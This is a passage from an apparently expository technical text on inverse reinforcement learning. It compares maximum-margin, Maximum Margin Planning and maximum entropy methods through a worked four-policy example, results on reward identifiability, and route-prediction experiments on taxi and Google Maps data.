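| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
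| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The safe policy is the worst of the three when judged by its largest mismatch, because it mostly uses one lane and the demonstrator used them all. Collisions are brief, so even the policy that causes them on purpose has a smaller mismatch. If the reward depended only on lanes, the safe policy could score that far below the demonstrator. The demonstrator's steering around other cars is evidence against such a reward, but little of that steering shows up in the feature totals.

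## Does the widest margin pick out the expert's real reward?

The widest margin picks out the expert's real reward only by luck. The guarantees on the learner's behaviour hold for every reward of the permitted size, so a learner can meet them after training on a reward far from the expert's. The earlier four-policy example of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm shows how.

### The cone of consistent rewards

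In that example the expert follows C, at (3, 2), rather than A at (0, 0), B at (4, 0) or D at (0, 3). C is at least as good as B when 3w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 4w₁, so w₂ must be at least half of w₁. C is at least as good as D when w₂ is at most three times w₁. Any w with a positive w₁ and a ratio w₂/w₁ between 1/2 and 3 therefore explains the expert's choice.

These weight vectors, drawn as arrows from the origin, fill a wedge 45 degrees wide. With more features, the wedge becomes a cone with flat sides. Larian, Lin and colleagues call this cone a behavioural equivalence class in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026). They limit the length of w to 1 and use the cone's volume to measure how ambiguous the reward is.

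The true weights, (0.6, 0.4), have a ratio of 2/3. The run that started from D trained its last policy on (0.6, 0.8), with a ratio of 4/3. Both vectors lie inside the cone, and the expert's behaviour doesn't favour either one.

The recovered weights match the true ones on C but not on how B compares with D. B is worth 2.4 under both, but D is worth 2.4 under the recovered weights and only 1.2 under the true ones. The tie between B and D comes from the method, because a maximum-margin reward gives equal values to all the learner's policies that are support vectors, as B and D both are.

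Suppose the environment changes so that the only available policies have feature expectations (2, 0) and (0, 2). Their values are 1.2 and 1.6 under the recovered weights, so a learner trained on those weights picks the second. But their true values are 1.2 and 0.8, so the learner gets a third less than it could have, even though it matched the expert perfectly in the old environment.

The margin also exaggerates how strongly the expert prefers its own policy. Under the true weights, C leads B by only 0.2, or 0.28 when those weights are scaled to length 1, whereas the recovered weights give C a lead of 1 over both B and D.

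### The starting policy and the units

The recovered reward depends on choices unrelated to the expert, such as the learner's first policy and the units in which an engineer records each feature.

Suppose the engineer doubles all the values of the second feature by changing its unit. C's point becomes (3, 4). A run that starts from A, at the origin, first trains on weights that point from A to the expert, so they are proportional to (3, 4) in the new units. One old unit of the second feature equals two new ones, so these weights are (3, 8) in the old units. C is still the best policy under them, with a value of 25 against 24 for D, so the run stops.

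This table gives the last reward that separated the expert from the learner, always converted to the original units. The true weights are proportional to (3, 2).

| First policy | Second feature | Last separating reward | Values of B and D | Values of (2, 0) and (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original | (3, 2) | 12 and 6 | 6 and 4 |
| A | Doubled | (3, 8) | 12 and 24 | 6 and 16 |
| B or D | Either | (3, 4) | 12 and 12 | 6 and 8 |
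| C | Either | None | – | – |

The first row has exactly the right direction only by coincidence. The run from A returns the direction of the expert's point, (3, 2), which happens to be the direction of the true weights. If the true weights were (0.5, 0.5), the expert would still follow C, and the run would still return (3, 2).

In the second row, doubling the feature quadruples its weight relative to the first. The expert's total for that feature doubles, which doubles the weight, and converting back to the old units doubles it again. D now ranks above B, although the expert and its preferences have not changed. Runs from B or D are unaffected because they end with B and D tied, and a tie does not depend on units. If the learner starts from C, it matches the expert at once, so the algorithm never finds a separating reward.

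*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* describes a selection rule in which the user names a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse than the demonstrators, and the method picks the feasible reward with the largest gap between the demonstrators and the baseline. In this example, applying the rule to the consistent weight vectors of length 1 gives the direction (3, 2) for baseline A, (1, 3) for B and (2, 1) for D. The last two are opposite edges of the cone. The choice of baseline determines the direction, but it adds information about the reward only if the user knows, rather than guesses, that the baseline is much worse.

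### Why the final separation has no direction

The weights point from the learner's closest mixture of policies to the expert. As the mixture approaches the expert, the difference between them shrinks towards the zero vector, which has no direction.

The direction can become unreliable well before that. Suppose the real difference is (0.01, 0), but the average over the demonstrations is off by (−0.01, 0.02). The computed difference is then (0, 0.02), which puts all the weight on the wrong feature. As further rounds improve the learner's behaviour, the difference shrinks and sampling error distorts its direction more. Weights from an earlier round are less sensitive to this error, but they depend more on which poor policies the learner had tried by then.

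### Reading the driving weights

In the driving experiment, Abbeel and Ng printed the weights behind each selected policy but cautioned that "our theory makes no guarantee about any set of weights w found". They added that the values generally make intuitive sense. The printed weights cover six of the 15 features; the other nine record the distance to the nearest car in the lane.

| Style | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
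|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | −0.077 | −0.044 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 | −0.004 |
| Nasty | 0.234 | −0.110 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 | −0.006 |
| Right lane nice | −0.106 | −0.005 | −0.057 | −0.039 | 0.093 | 0.008 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.108 | 0.000 | −0.049 | −0.067 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Middle lane | 0.009 | −0.011 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 | −0.015 |

Many of the weights have signs that make sense. The nice driver's weights penalise collisions and leaving the road, and reward the right lane most. The two nasty styles have large positive weights on collisions.

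The sizes of the weights are harder to interpret. The car is always in exactly one of the five positions across the road, so the expert's shares of time in them add up to 1, and so do those of any mixture of the learner's policies. If each weight is the difference between the expert's share and the mixture's, scaled or not, the five position weights must add up to zero, and they do in every row, to within rounding. Each weight therefore measures how much more often a feature occurred under the expert than under the learner's earlier policies. If the feature never occurred under the expert, the weight reflects only how often it occurred under those policies.

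The middle-lane driver shows the effect most clearly. That driver spent the whole two minutes in the middle lane, so nothing in the record distinguishes the other four positions. Yet the right lane has a weight of −0.510 and the off-road strip beside it has a weight of −0.015, because the mixture spent about 33 times as long in the right lane as on that strip. If roadworks closed the middle lane, these position weights would favour leaving the road over using either open lane. The driver's stated style, staying in the middle lane and ignoring other cars, implies no such preference.

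The nasty driver never left the road on either side, but the weights penalise the left side about 20 times as much as the right. For the "right lane nasty" style, the right lane has a slightly higher weight than the off-road strip, although the driver aimed to stay off the road except to hit cars. The policy trained on those weights still drove mostly off the road, presumably because of the distance features, which the table omits.

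### Does a wide margin generalise?

One argument for the method comes from classification, where a wide margin is a reason to trust a boundary to classify new points correctly. *Learning from Failures* (2025) describes the margin constraint as inspired by support vector machines and intended to keep the expert's behaviour distinct enough from the alternatives.

The theory of classification assumes that the training points are independent draws from some distribution and that future points will come from the same one. A margin that is wide compared with the spread of the points then limits the share of future points that the classifier gets wrong. These assumptions do not hold for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. It has a single expert point and generates all the others itself, each to score as highly as possible under the previous reward. A new environment also changes which points are attainable.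 The outcomes (2, 0) and (0, 2) did not come from the process that produced A, B and D.

Even where the theory applies, it guarantees accurate labels, not a correct weight vector. Two classifiers with quite different weights can agree on nearly every point they are given. Accurate labels are enough for sorting photographs, but learning what the expert values requires the weights themselves.

A wide margin is a bad sign for identifying the expert's real reward. Suppose w has length 1 and puts the expert at least t ahead of every competitor, and no competitor's point is further than L from the expert's. Replacing w with another vector w′ changes each lead by at most L times the distance between w and w′, so every vector within t/L of w also puts the expert first. In the example, t is 1 and L is 3.61, so every vector within 0.28 of (0.6, 0.8) is consistent. For the same L, a wider margin guarantees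 a larger region of rewards that explain the expert equally well.

A wide margin is useful because it keeps the expert's policy optimal when the observer's estimates are slightly wrong, as Komanduru and Honorio showed for estimated dynamics. Gammelli and colleagues argue that maximum-margin methods are highly effective when a single reward is clearly better than the alternatives. But if the data leave only a narrow cone of rewards, almost any rule for choosing from it will pick one close to the expert's real reward.

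Experiments on new tasks give some evidence about the wider cones. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied experts who pursued different goals under the same safety limits. In 10 × 10 grids, the limits restricted how often an agent could visit ten particular cells. They used inverse reinforcement learning to infer rewards or a shared penalty from the demonstrations, then combined the result with a new goal. None of the three versions learned safe policies in the grids. In a driving simulator, the learner violated the limits much more often when its goal changed from turning at a junction to going straight on, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size for the new reward.

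Those results came from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and Lindner and colleagues report that a maximum-margin version gave qualitatively similar ones. Ambiguity only partly explains the failures. Some would have occurred no matter how well the method chose its reward, because the best policy under a limit on total visits may have to choose actions at random, while any ordinary reward has an optimal policy that never does.

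### What perfect knowledge of the policy reveals

A different rule for choosing from the cone cannot recover information that the behaviour does not contain. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out exactly how much an optimal policy reveals, and they name the algorithms of 2000 and 2004 as cases covered by the result. Suppose an observer knows every optimal action in every state, and the reward may depend on the state, the action and the next state. All the rewards that fit come from this recipe:

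1. Give each state s any number Ψ(s), which will serve as its value.
2. For each optimal action, set the expected reward so that it and the discounted average of Ψ over the next states add up to Ψ(s).
3. For every other action, make that sum fall short of Ψ(s) by any positive amount.

The shortfalls in step 3 measure how strongly the expert prefers its own actions, and the observer can set each one freely. Recorded trajectories constrain the reward even less than the full policy does, because in states the expert never visits, the reward can take almost any value as long as it doesn't make going there attractive.

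Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that optimal behaviour generally does not reveal how the expert ranks the other policies. In every environment except one with a single state and two actions, there are two rewards that have the same optimal policies but rank the rest differently. The weights (3, 2) and (3, 8) are an example in the four-policy case.

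An observer can learn more from an expert who makes mistakes than from a perfect one, if the observer knows how the mistakes depend on value. Suppose the expert picks each of the four policies with a probability proportional to e raised to that policy's value. It then picks C 1.22 times as often as B and 4.06 times as often as D. The natural logarithms of these ratios, 0.2 and 1.4, are C's leads over B and D. Solving −w₁ + 2w₂ = 0.2 and 3w₁ − w₂ = 1.4 gives (0.6, 0.4), the true weights. Skalse and Abate showed that, under two standard models of noisy experts, an observer with unlimited data from one environment can similarly learn how the true reward ranks all the policies there.

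Even that ranking may not carry over to another environment. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1 for both states has the same average as a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other, so the two rewards produce the same behaviour. If the first state's probability rises to 90 per cent, the averages become 1 and 1.8. Skalse and Abate proved that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, two previously indistinguishable rewards can differ as much as their measure of distance permits. This result requires rewards that depend on the next state as well as the present state and action, so it does not apply to the state rewards R(s) in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which are ambiguous for the other reasons above.

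### Several environments or discount factors

Observing the expert under different conditions narrows down the reward. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch considered experts who receive a bonus of known size for keeping their choices random. With N states and k actions, a reward that depends on both consists of Nk numbers. The expert's action probabilities supply only N(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The N missing numbers correspond to the values of the states, which the observer can choose freely. Each choice gives exactly one reward that explains the policy.

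The expert's behavior alone may not show whether an action is attractive because of its immediate reward or because of where it leads. Observing a second expert with the same reward but a different discount factor or different transition probabilities can separate the two, because the difference changes the value of where an action leads but not its immediate reward. With N states and k actions, the two sets of observations give Nk equations for 2N unknown state values. Unless the two experts' conditions are too alike, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant. Slightly different conditions may be enough in principle, but small errors in the estimated policies then cause large errors in the reward.

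The proof depends on the randomness. Cao and colleagues note that very little can be said about the reward of an expert who always takes the best action. For that expert, a second environment adds inequalities instead of equations. If the expert in the four-policy example also faced the choice between (2, 0) and (0, 2), it would take the first, which shows that w₂ is at most w₁. This would narrow the wedge of consistent rewards from 45 degrees to 18.

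### Repeated tasks with corrections

An observer who can design the choices can keep shrinking the wedge of possible weights. For example, the observer can offer the expert a choice between (2, 0) and (0, x), and vary x. Under the true weights, the two options have equal value when x is 3, so the expert takes the first whenever x is below 3. Each answer can halve the range in which this turning point could lie, and the turning point gives the ratio of the weights.

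*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) turns this kind of binary search into an algorithm that tests all the states at once. In each state, the expert can either stay or move to a reference state with reward 0. For each task, the learner adds a known bonus or penalty to the expert's hidden reward for each state. If the expert stays, the total must be at least zero, and if it leaves, the total must be at most zero. Ten tasks locate every state's reward to within about a thousandth, on a scale from −1 to 1, however many states there are. Because the learner knows the size of the added reward, the method also recovers the size of the hidden one.

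Few observers have that much control. Amin and colleagues therefore also analysed a learner that has to take whatever tasks come, with a person who corrects it after any mistake that costs more than ε:

1. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains every reward it still considers possible.
2. In each task, it acts on the reward at the centre of the ellipsoid.
3. After a mistake, the person shows the optimal behaviour, which rules out the half of the ellipsoid on one side of a plane through the centre.
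4. The learner fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the remaining half and continues.

With d features, suitably scaled, the learner makes at most 2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d/ε) mistakes, however many tasks it faces. For two features and ε = 0.1, the limit is 48. The learner may still never identify the reward, because if the same task keeps recurring, it can get no new information about the reward, even though it need not repeat its mistake.

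This learner picks a reward from the middle of the possible set, much as the maximum-margin method does. The choice is justified here because each mistake made from the centre rules out a substantial part of the remaining set. Abbeel and Ng's learner gets no corrections after it moves to a new environment, so it can't fix a wrong guess there.

### Choosing where to watch the expert

Larian and colleagues recently studied which environments are worth observing. They proved that even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves a wrong reward that a second would rule out, if the second allows feature differences that no combination of those in the first can produce. They also compared demonstrations with comparisons between pairs of trajectories. With only five queries, demonstrations narrowed the cone most, because each one implies many inequalities. With unlimited queries, comparisons did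 better, since they can also rank bad trajectories against each other. In the four-policy example, learning that the expert prefers B to D would lower the largest possible ratio from 3 to 4/3. That would still not settle the choice between (2, 0) and (0, 2), which changes at a ratio of 1.

Larian and colleagues then tested a maximum-margin learner on 50 small grids with the same reward but different layouts, ten of which were held out. When a teacher picked grids and feedback that covered as many different inequalities as possible, the learner lost no value in the held-out grids. With the same number of queries chosen at random, it lost a substantial amount, even though the random demonstrations came from slightly more grids on average. How well the margin rule generalised therefore depended on the data. The teacher knew the true reward, so the result shows how to communicate a reward efficiently,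 not how to discover one.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses the environments in which the expert demonstrates. The expert's reward is linear in known features, and its choices are random to a known degree. The learner first cycles through the available environments to estimate the reward roughly. After this warm-up, it repeatedly requests a demonstration in the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward it has estimated least precisely. From then on, the bound on its loss shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations and does not depend on how many environments are available. In an environment outside that set, there can be a further error from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, and more demonstrations cannot remove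 it.

The experiments tested the method on random problems with 20 states and five actions. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments and was then scored by its worst loss across 1,000 new ones. The table gives that loss multiplied by 100. In the evenly varied sets, every pair of environments differed by a similar amount, and in the unevenly varied sets some pairs differed much more than others.

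| Method | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Actions copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the evenly varied sets, using several environments mattered more than choosing them cleverly. The last two rows show that a reward learned in a single environment transferred slightly worse than copying the expert's actions, despite the old argument that a reward transfers better than a policy.

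In another test, the learner could choose among 100 mazes, and it often picked ones in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the squares it could reach had the same reward. A learner that chose its mazes without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did with 100 demonstrations.

Sometimes many agents act in the only available environment. For this case, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) pool data from agents with different rewards, assuming that all the rewards are combinations of a few shared components. Each agent then does not have to visit every state, as long as others do. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves finite-sample guarantees for recovering the rewards and for learning policies in new environments.

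### Choosing a reward when no more data is available

An observer with a fixed record must still decide how to handle the rewards it cannot tell apart. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, criticise most existing methods for treating an arbitrary reward from the feasible set as the true one without estimating the loss this could cause. They propose first deciding what the reward will be used for, then choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case loss over all feasible rewards.

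Suppose we use the four-policy data to estimate how much better B is than D for the expert, with weights of length 1. Across the cone, the difference ranges from −1.58 to 2.24. The midpoint, 0.33, has the smallest worst-case error, 1.91. The true difference is 1.66. The maximum-margin reward (0.6, 0.8) gives a difference of 0, with no indication that this could be wrong by as much as 2.24.

Another option is to average the feasible rewards. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives formulas for such an average, which depends only on the expert's policy and the states it visits. In the four-policy example, averaging all the consistent directions equally gives about (0.66, 0.76). This correctly ranks B above D but still ranks (0, 2) above (2, 0). The average also depends on the units, because evenly spread directions become uneven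 when the units change.

Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case error is useful because it shows which questions we can answer from the data. For instance, C is better than A by 2.85 to 3.61 across the cone, so an estimate of 3.23 is wrong by at most 0.38.

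## What can be done when the expert is imperfect?

If an expert makes mistakes, there may be no useful reward that makes it optimal. In the four-policy example, with A at (0, 0), B at (4, 0), C at (3, 2) and D at (0, 3), only the zero reward makes an expert at (2, 1) optimal. That point lies inside the triangle formed by A, B and D, so for any nonzero weights, at least one of those three policies scores higher than the expert.

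The 2004 algorithm copies this expert, for example with the earlier mixture of one-half B, one-third D and one-sixth A. Under the true weights, (0.6, 0.4), this mixture is worth 1.6, while B alone is worth 2.4 and C 2.6. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert tries to maximise its reward "without necessarily succeeding", and their learner copies the expert's failures too.

To do better, a method has to assume something about the expert's mistakes. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University proposed two such methods within two years. Maximum Margin Planning lets the expert fall short of the margin but penalizes the shortfall, and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning treats the mistakes as random.

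### Maximum Margin Planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, let the programme violate a margin constraint if it pays for the violation. They also demanded a wider margin over policies that behave less like the expert. For a single demonstration, their programme is to

minimise ½‖w‖₂² + κζ

subject to w·µ_E + ζ ≥ w·µ(π) + L(π) for every policy π.

The loss L(π) is a number the designer assigns to each policy according to how far it departs from the expert's behaviour. In route planning, it can be the number of map squares that a route crosses and the teacher's route does not. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results by smoothing this count, so that a route close to the teacher's has a small loss. The slack ζ covers the worst violation, and κ sets the penalty on it. As in the support vector machine, the programme minimises the length of w while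 achieving the required leads.

Suppose first that the expert follows C. Give B and D a loss of 1, A a loss of 2 and C itself a loss of 0, and set κ to 10. Without slack, the weights must satisfy

- −w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1, for the lead over B;
- 3w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1, for the lead over D;
- 3w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 2, for the lead over A.

The shortest vector that meets all three conditions is (0.6, 0.8), the reward that the 2004 algorithm found in its run from D. The leads over B and D are exactly 1, and the lead over A is 3.4. Changing the losses of B or D changes the answer, although the expert still does exactly the same thing:

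| Loss of B | Loss of D | Weights | Value of B | Value of C | Value of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 3 | (1.4, 1.2) | 5.6 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1 | (1, 2) | 4 | 7 | 6 |

The second row ranks B above D, as the true weights do, and the third ranks D above B. In every row, the expert's lead over each of the two policies equals that policy's loss. The ranking of B and D therefore comes entirely from the loss the designer chose.

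This helps if the designer knows something about the task. Ratliff and colleagues suggest using the loss to mark some choices as poor, so that the learned reward scores the teacher's choices well above them. They also suggest keeping the weights near a prior guess, or requiring one kind of terrain to have at least twice the cost of another. But a loss that counts squares the teacher didn't visit measures how different a route is, which may have little to do with how bad it is. A parallel road that the teacher would have liked just as much gets a large loss because it shares no squares with the teacher's road.

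### What slack does for the expert at (2, 1)

The loss matters even more when the expert is imperfect. Suppose the expert at (2, 1) follows a clumsy policy of its own with a loss of 0, and each of the other four policies has a loss of 1. For any non-zero w, some policy scores higher than the expert, so the slack must be larger than 1. With w = 0, every policy ties and the slack is exactly 1. The programme therefore returns the zero reward, however heavily it penalises slack.

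Doubling the loss of one policy is enough to produce a non-zero reward:

| Policy with a loss of 2 | Weights | Best policies under them | True values of those policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | All | 0 to 2.6 |
| A | (0.25, 0.125) | B and C | 2.4 and 2.6 |
| B | (−0.25, 0) | A and D | 0 and 1.2 |

The learner beats the expert's 1.6 if the designer correctly singles out A as a bad policy, but does worse than the expert if the designer singles out B instead.

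Gammelli and colleagues write that slack lets the method compute a "nontrivial and informative reward vector" even when demonstrations are imperfect. In this example, slack only ensures that the constraints have a solution. The reward is informative because the losses are unequal, so its quality depends on the designer's judgement in setting them.

### Planning with the loss added

The programme has one constraint for every policy, so nobody could write it out for a real map. Ratliff and colleagues give an equivalent version with a number of constraints proportional to the number of state–action pairs, but even that can be too large for a standard solver. Their remedy is to eliminate the slack. At the solution, ζ is exactly as large as the worst violation, so the problem becomes minimising a single function of w:

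c(w) = max over π of [w·µ(π) + L(π)] − w·µ_E + (λ/2)‖w‖₂², where λ = 1/κ.

This is a hinge loss, which also underlies many classifiers. The function is convex, but it has corners where the highest-scoring policy changes, and it has no gradient there. Ratliff and colleagues instead used a subgradient, which is the slope of any flat surface that touches the function at the current point and never rises above it.

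The loss adds up over states and actions, just as the reward does. An ordinary planner can therefore find the maximum in c(w) if the loss is added to the reward for each state and action. One round of training then takes three steps:

1. Plan the best policy π* for the current reward plus the loss.
2. Compute the subgradient g = µ(π*) − µ_E + λw.
3. Replace w with w − αg, where α is the step size.

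This example uses expert C again, with the original losses, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.1, and starts from w = 0. In each round, the planner finds the policy with the highest total of reward and loss, and the step moves the weights towards C and away from that policy. Every reward is zero at first, so the planner finds A, which has the largest loss, and the weights move to (0.3, 0.2). B then has the highest total, 2.2, and the next step gives about (0.20, 0.40). D is highest after that, and the weights move to about (0.50, 0.29).

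The added loss makes training harder by rewarding the planner for leaving the expert's route. If the planner stays on the route anyway, it will also stay there once that reward is removed. With a constant step size, the weights quickly get close to the best values but may never settle on them. With steps that shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is the iteration number, the weights do reach the best values, but more slowly.

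Ratliff and colleagues also analysed a learner that receives one task at a time, proposes a route and then sees the correct one. If some fixed weight vector would have given every task its full margin, the learner's total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so its average loss per task falls towards zero. This bound does not depend on the size of the map. They note that the bound would be much weaker, and would grow with the map, if every wrong route required the same margin.

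### Learning routes from aerial data

Ratliff and colleagues tested the method on route planning for outdoor robots, using A*, a fast standard method for finding the best path on a map. In their first experiment, they made the features from one satellite image by sorting its colours into five classes and adding blurred versions of the resulting maps, so that each square also carried information about its surroundings. One demonstrated path followed a road, and another left it for the cover of trees. After training on just one of these paths, the planner did the same in a part of the image it had not trained on, following roads or keeping to the trees.

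The second experiment used laser measurements from a helicopter. The features described the height, reflectivity, colour and local shape of the ground. On new terrain, the learned routes often matched the teacher's. Where they differed, the learned routes still ran efficiently along roads and avoided buildings and grass.

Two other approaches did worse on the laser data:

- A classifier predicted the teacher's next move from the features of the current square and the distance and direction to the goal. It was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but its routes were poor. If mistakes were independent, a classifier with 85 per cent accuracy would get 20 moves in a row right only 4 per cent of the time.
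- A person labelled regions as having low, medium or high cost, and a regression learned costs from the labels. This person knew how the planner worked and had seen the cost maps from Maximum Margin Planning. The resulting map looked right, but the planned routes were much worse.

The labelling result is good evidence for learning costs through a planner, since a map can look sensible and still lead to bad routes. However, the comparison used the same kind of loss that Maximum Margin Planning trains to reduce. The teachers also drew routes that they wanted the robot to copy, so the experiments provide little evidence about poor experts.

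Later versions allowed non-linear rewards. Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues (2006), in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, trained simple classifiers or regressions to supply new features, and applied the method to legged robots as well as navigation. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell (2009), in *Learning to search*, developed a family of non-linear methods called LEARCH. They reported hundreds of kilometres of autonomous driving through natural terrain and listed imperfect demonstration among the practical challenges. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2009), in *Perceptual Interpretation for Autonomous Navigation through Dynamic Imitation Learning*, extended these methods to noisy and imperfect demonstrations, again on a large outdoor robot.

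### Criticisms of feature matching and of margins

Ratliff and colleagues objected that Abbeel and Ng's feature matching suits only an agent that acts nearly optimally in a Markov decision process and whose feature expectations the learner can nearly match. The algorithm doesn't require the first condition, since it accepts the expert at (2, 1), but that condition is a fair description of when copying an expert is worthwhile.

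Their other objection is that Abbeel and Ng's learner matches feature totals in one decision process, and those totals are not a sensible target in any other. A teacher who drives 2 kilometres on roads to reach one goal may need to drive 5 to reach another. Maximum Margin Planning gives each demonstration its own map, start, goal and slack, and looks for one weight vector that fits them all. A planner can then use that vector on a new map.

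The weights are used to produce routes similar to the expert's, and the decision process gives structure to the learner's output. Ratliff and colleagues make no claim about the expert's real reward and describe the method as agnostic about whether one exists.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) criticised both approaches. They argued that margins have serious drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. This often happens when the expert is imperfect, and it also happens with a good expert when the planner's model leaves out something the expert responds to, such as a traffic jam. For the expert at (2, 1), for example, no weights satisfy the programme's constraints without slack.

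Ziebart and colleagues objected to feature matching on the grounds that many different mixtures match an imperfect expert and that Abbeel and Ng give no principle for choosing between them. For example, a mixture that uses A three-eighths of the time, B one-eighth and C half also matches the expert at (2, 1). This mixture has the same value as the earlier one under every linear reward, but it behaves quite differently.

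### A probability for every route

Ziebart and colleagues chose among these mixtures with the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Of all the ways to distribute probability over trajectories that match the expert's average features, the principle selects the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference that the match does not require. In a deterministic world, the resulting probability of a trajectory ζ with feature totals f_ζ is

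P(ζ) = exp(w·f_ζ)/Z(w),

where Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. A poor trajectory is improbable but never impossible, so an expert who sometimes takes one does not contradict the model.

Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. The gradient is the expert's average features minus the model's, so each step raises the weight of any feature that the expert collects more of than the model predicts. Ratliff and colleagues' step has almost the same form, but it compares the expert with the single best policy for the reward plus the loss, rather than with an average over all trajectories. The expert's and model's averages match at the best weights, so a learner that follows the model has the same guarantee as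 Abbeel and Ng's.

The algorithm works backwards from the destination, because listing every trajectory on a road map would be impossible. It adds up the exponentiated rewards of the routes there, which gives the probability of each action in each state. It then works forwards from the start to find how often the learner visits each state.

The four policies can be treated as routes that the expert at (2, 1) might take on different days. The maximum entropy distribution gives A a probability of 26 per cent, B 32, C 24 and D 18. The weights are about (0.05, −0.13), and the second has the wrong sign. This happens because an agent who picked routes at random would average (1.75, 1.25). The expert has slightly more of the first feature than that agent and slightly less of the second, so the first weight is slightly positive and the second slightly negative.

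The method works much better if the expert's mistakes fit the model, as they do for the earlier expert who chose among the four policies with exponential probabilities. That expert averages about (2.93, 1.28), which is also inside the region formed by the four policies, so only a zero reward would make it optimal. Maximum entropy still recovers the expert's true weights. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the entropy term lets the algorithm treat poor actions as random mistakes. But if an expert always makes the same mistake, for example because it never learned about a shortcut, the method will interpret that mistake as a preference.

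### The ambiguity that remains

Maximum entropy determines which distribution over trajectories the learner should follow. It also rules out the zero reward unless the expert's average features match those of an agent that picks trajectories uniformly at random. In a deterministic world with a fixed list of features, it usually leaves one best weight vector.

The length of that vector still depends on how noisy the observer assumes the expert to be, and assuming twice as much noise doubles every weight. When all trips are the same length, the observer still cannot detect a constant added to the reward. A richer list of features also brings back the ambiguity over state values that Cao and colleagues described.

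Random transitions create another problem. The 2008 method approximates their effect by multiplying each trajectory's exponential weight by the probability of its transitions. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0 for certain, and another gives 2 or −2 with equal probability. The average rewards are equal, but the exponential of 2 is so much larger than that of −2 that the model gives the gamble a probability of 79 per cent. An expert who is indifferent between the two actions would therefore appear to dislike the gamble. Gleave and Toyer recommend using causal entropy when transitions are random, because it counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. With causal entropy, the model gives each action a probability of one half.

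### Tests on taxis and Google Maps

Ziebart and colleagues compared the methods on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose satellite positioning records covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments. Each route had 22 features, which counted miles on each kind of road and turns of each type. After discarding unsuitable trips, they trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on 7,403 others. Each method predicted a route from the start and destination:

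| Method | Share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90 per cent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum Margin Planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noisy choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The third method assigns probabilities to actions one junction at a time, as some Bayesian methods do. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share the first turn. This method gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each. Maximum entropy gives each route a third, because it assigns probabilities to whole routes.

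The results support Ziebart and colleagues' criticism of margins, since real drivers differ from one another and respond to things the map leaves out. Their method beat Maximum Margin Planning by 3.5 percentage points of distance, slightly more than Maximum Margin Planning beat the fastest route. But the test measured how well each method predicted behaviour, and nobody knew the drivers' true reward.

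A much larger comparison ranked the methods in the same order. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports how often each method predicted a traveller's exact route in nine metropolitan areas. For driving with a linear reward, the margin method predicted 42.4 per cent of routes, a baseline with hand-tuned penalties 42.7 per cent, and maximum entropy 45.2 per cent. When every road segment had its own reward, the margin method reached 48.5 per cent and maximum entropy 49.2 per cent. Changing the reward model therefore improved accuracy more than switching from the margin method to maximum entropy.

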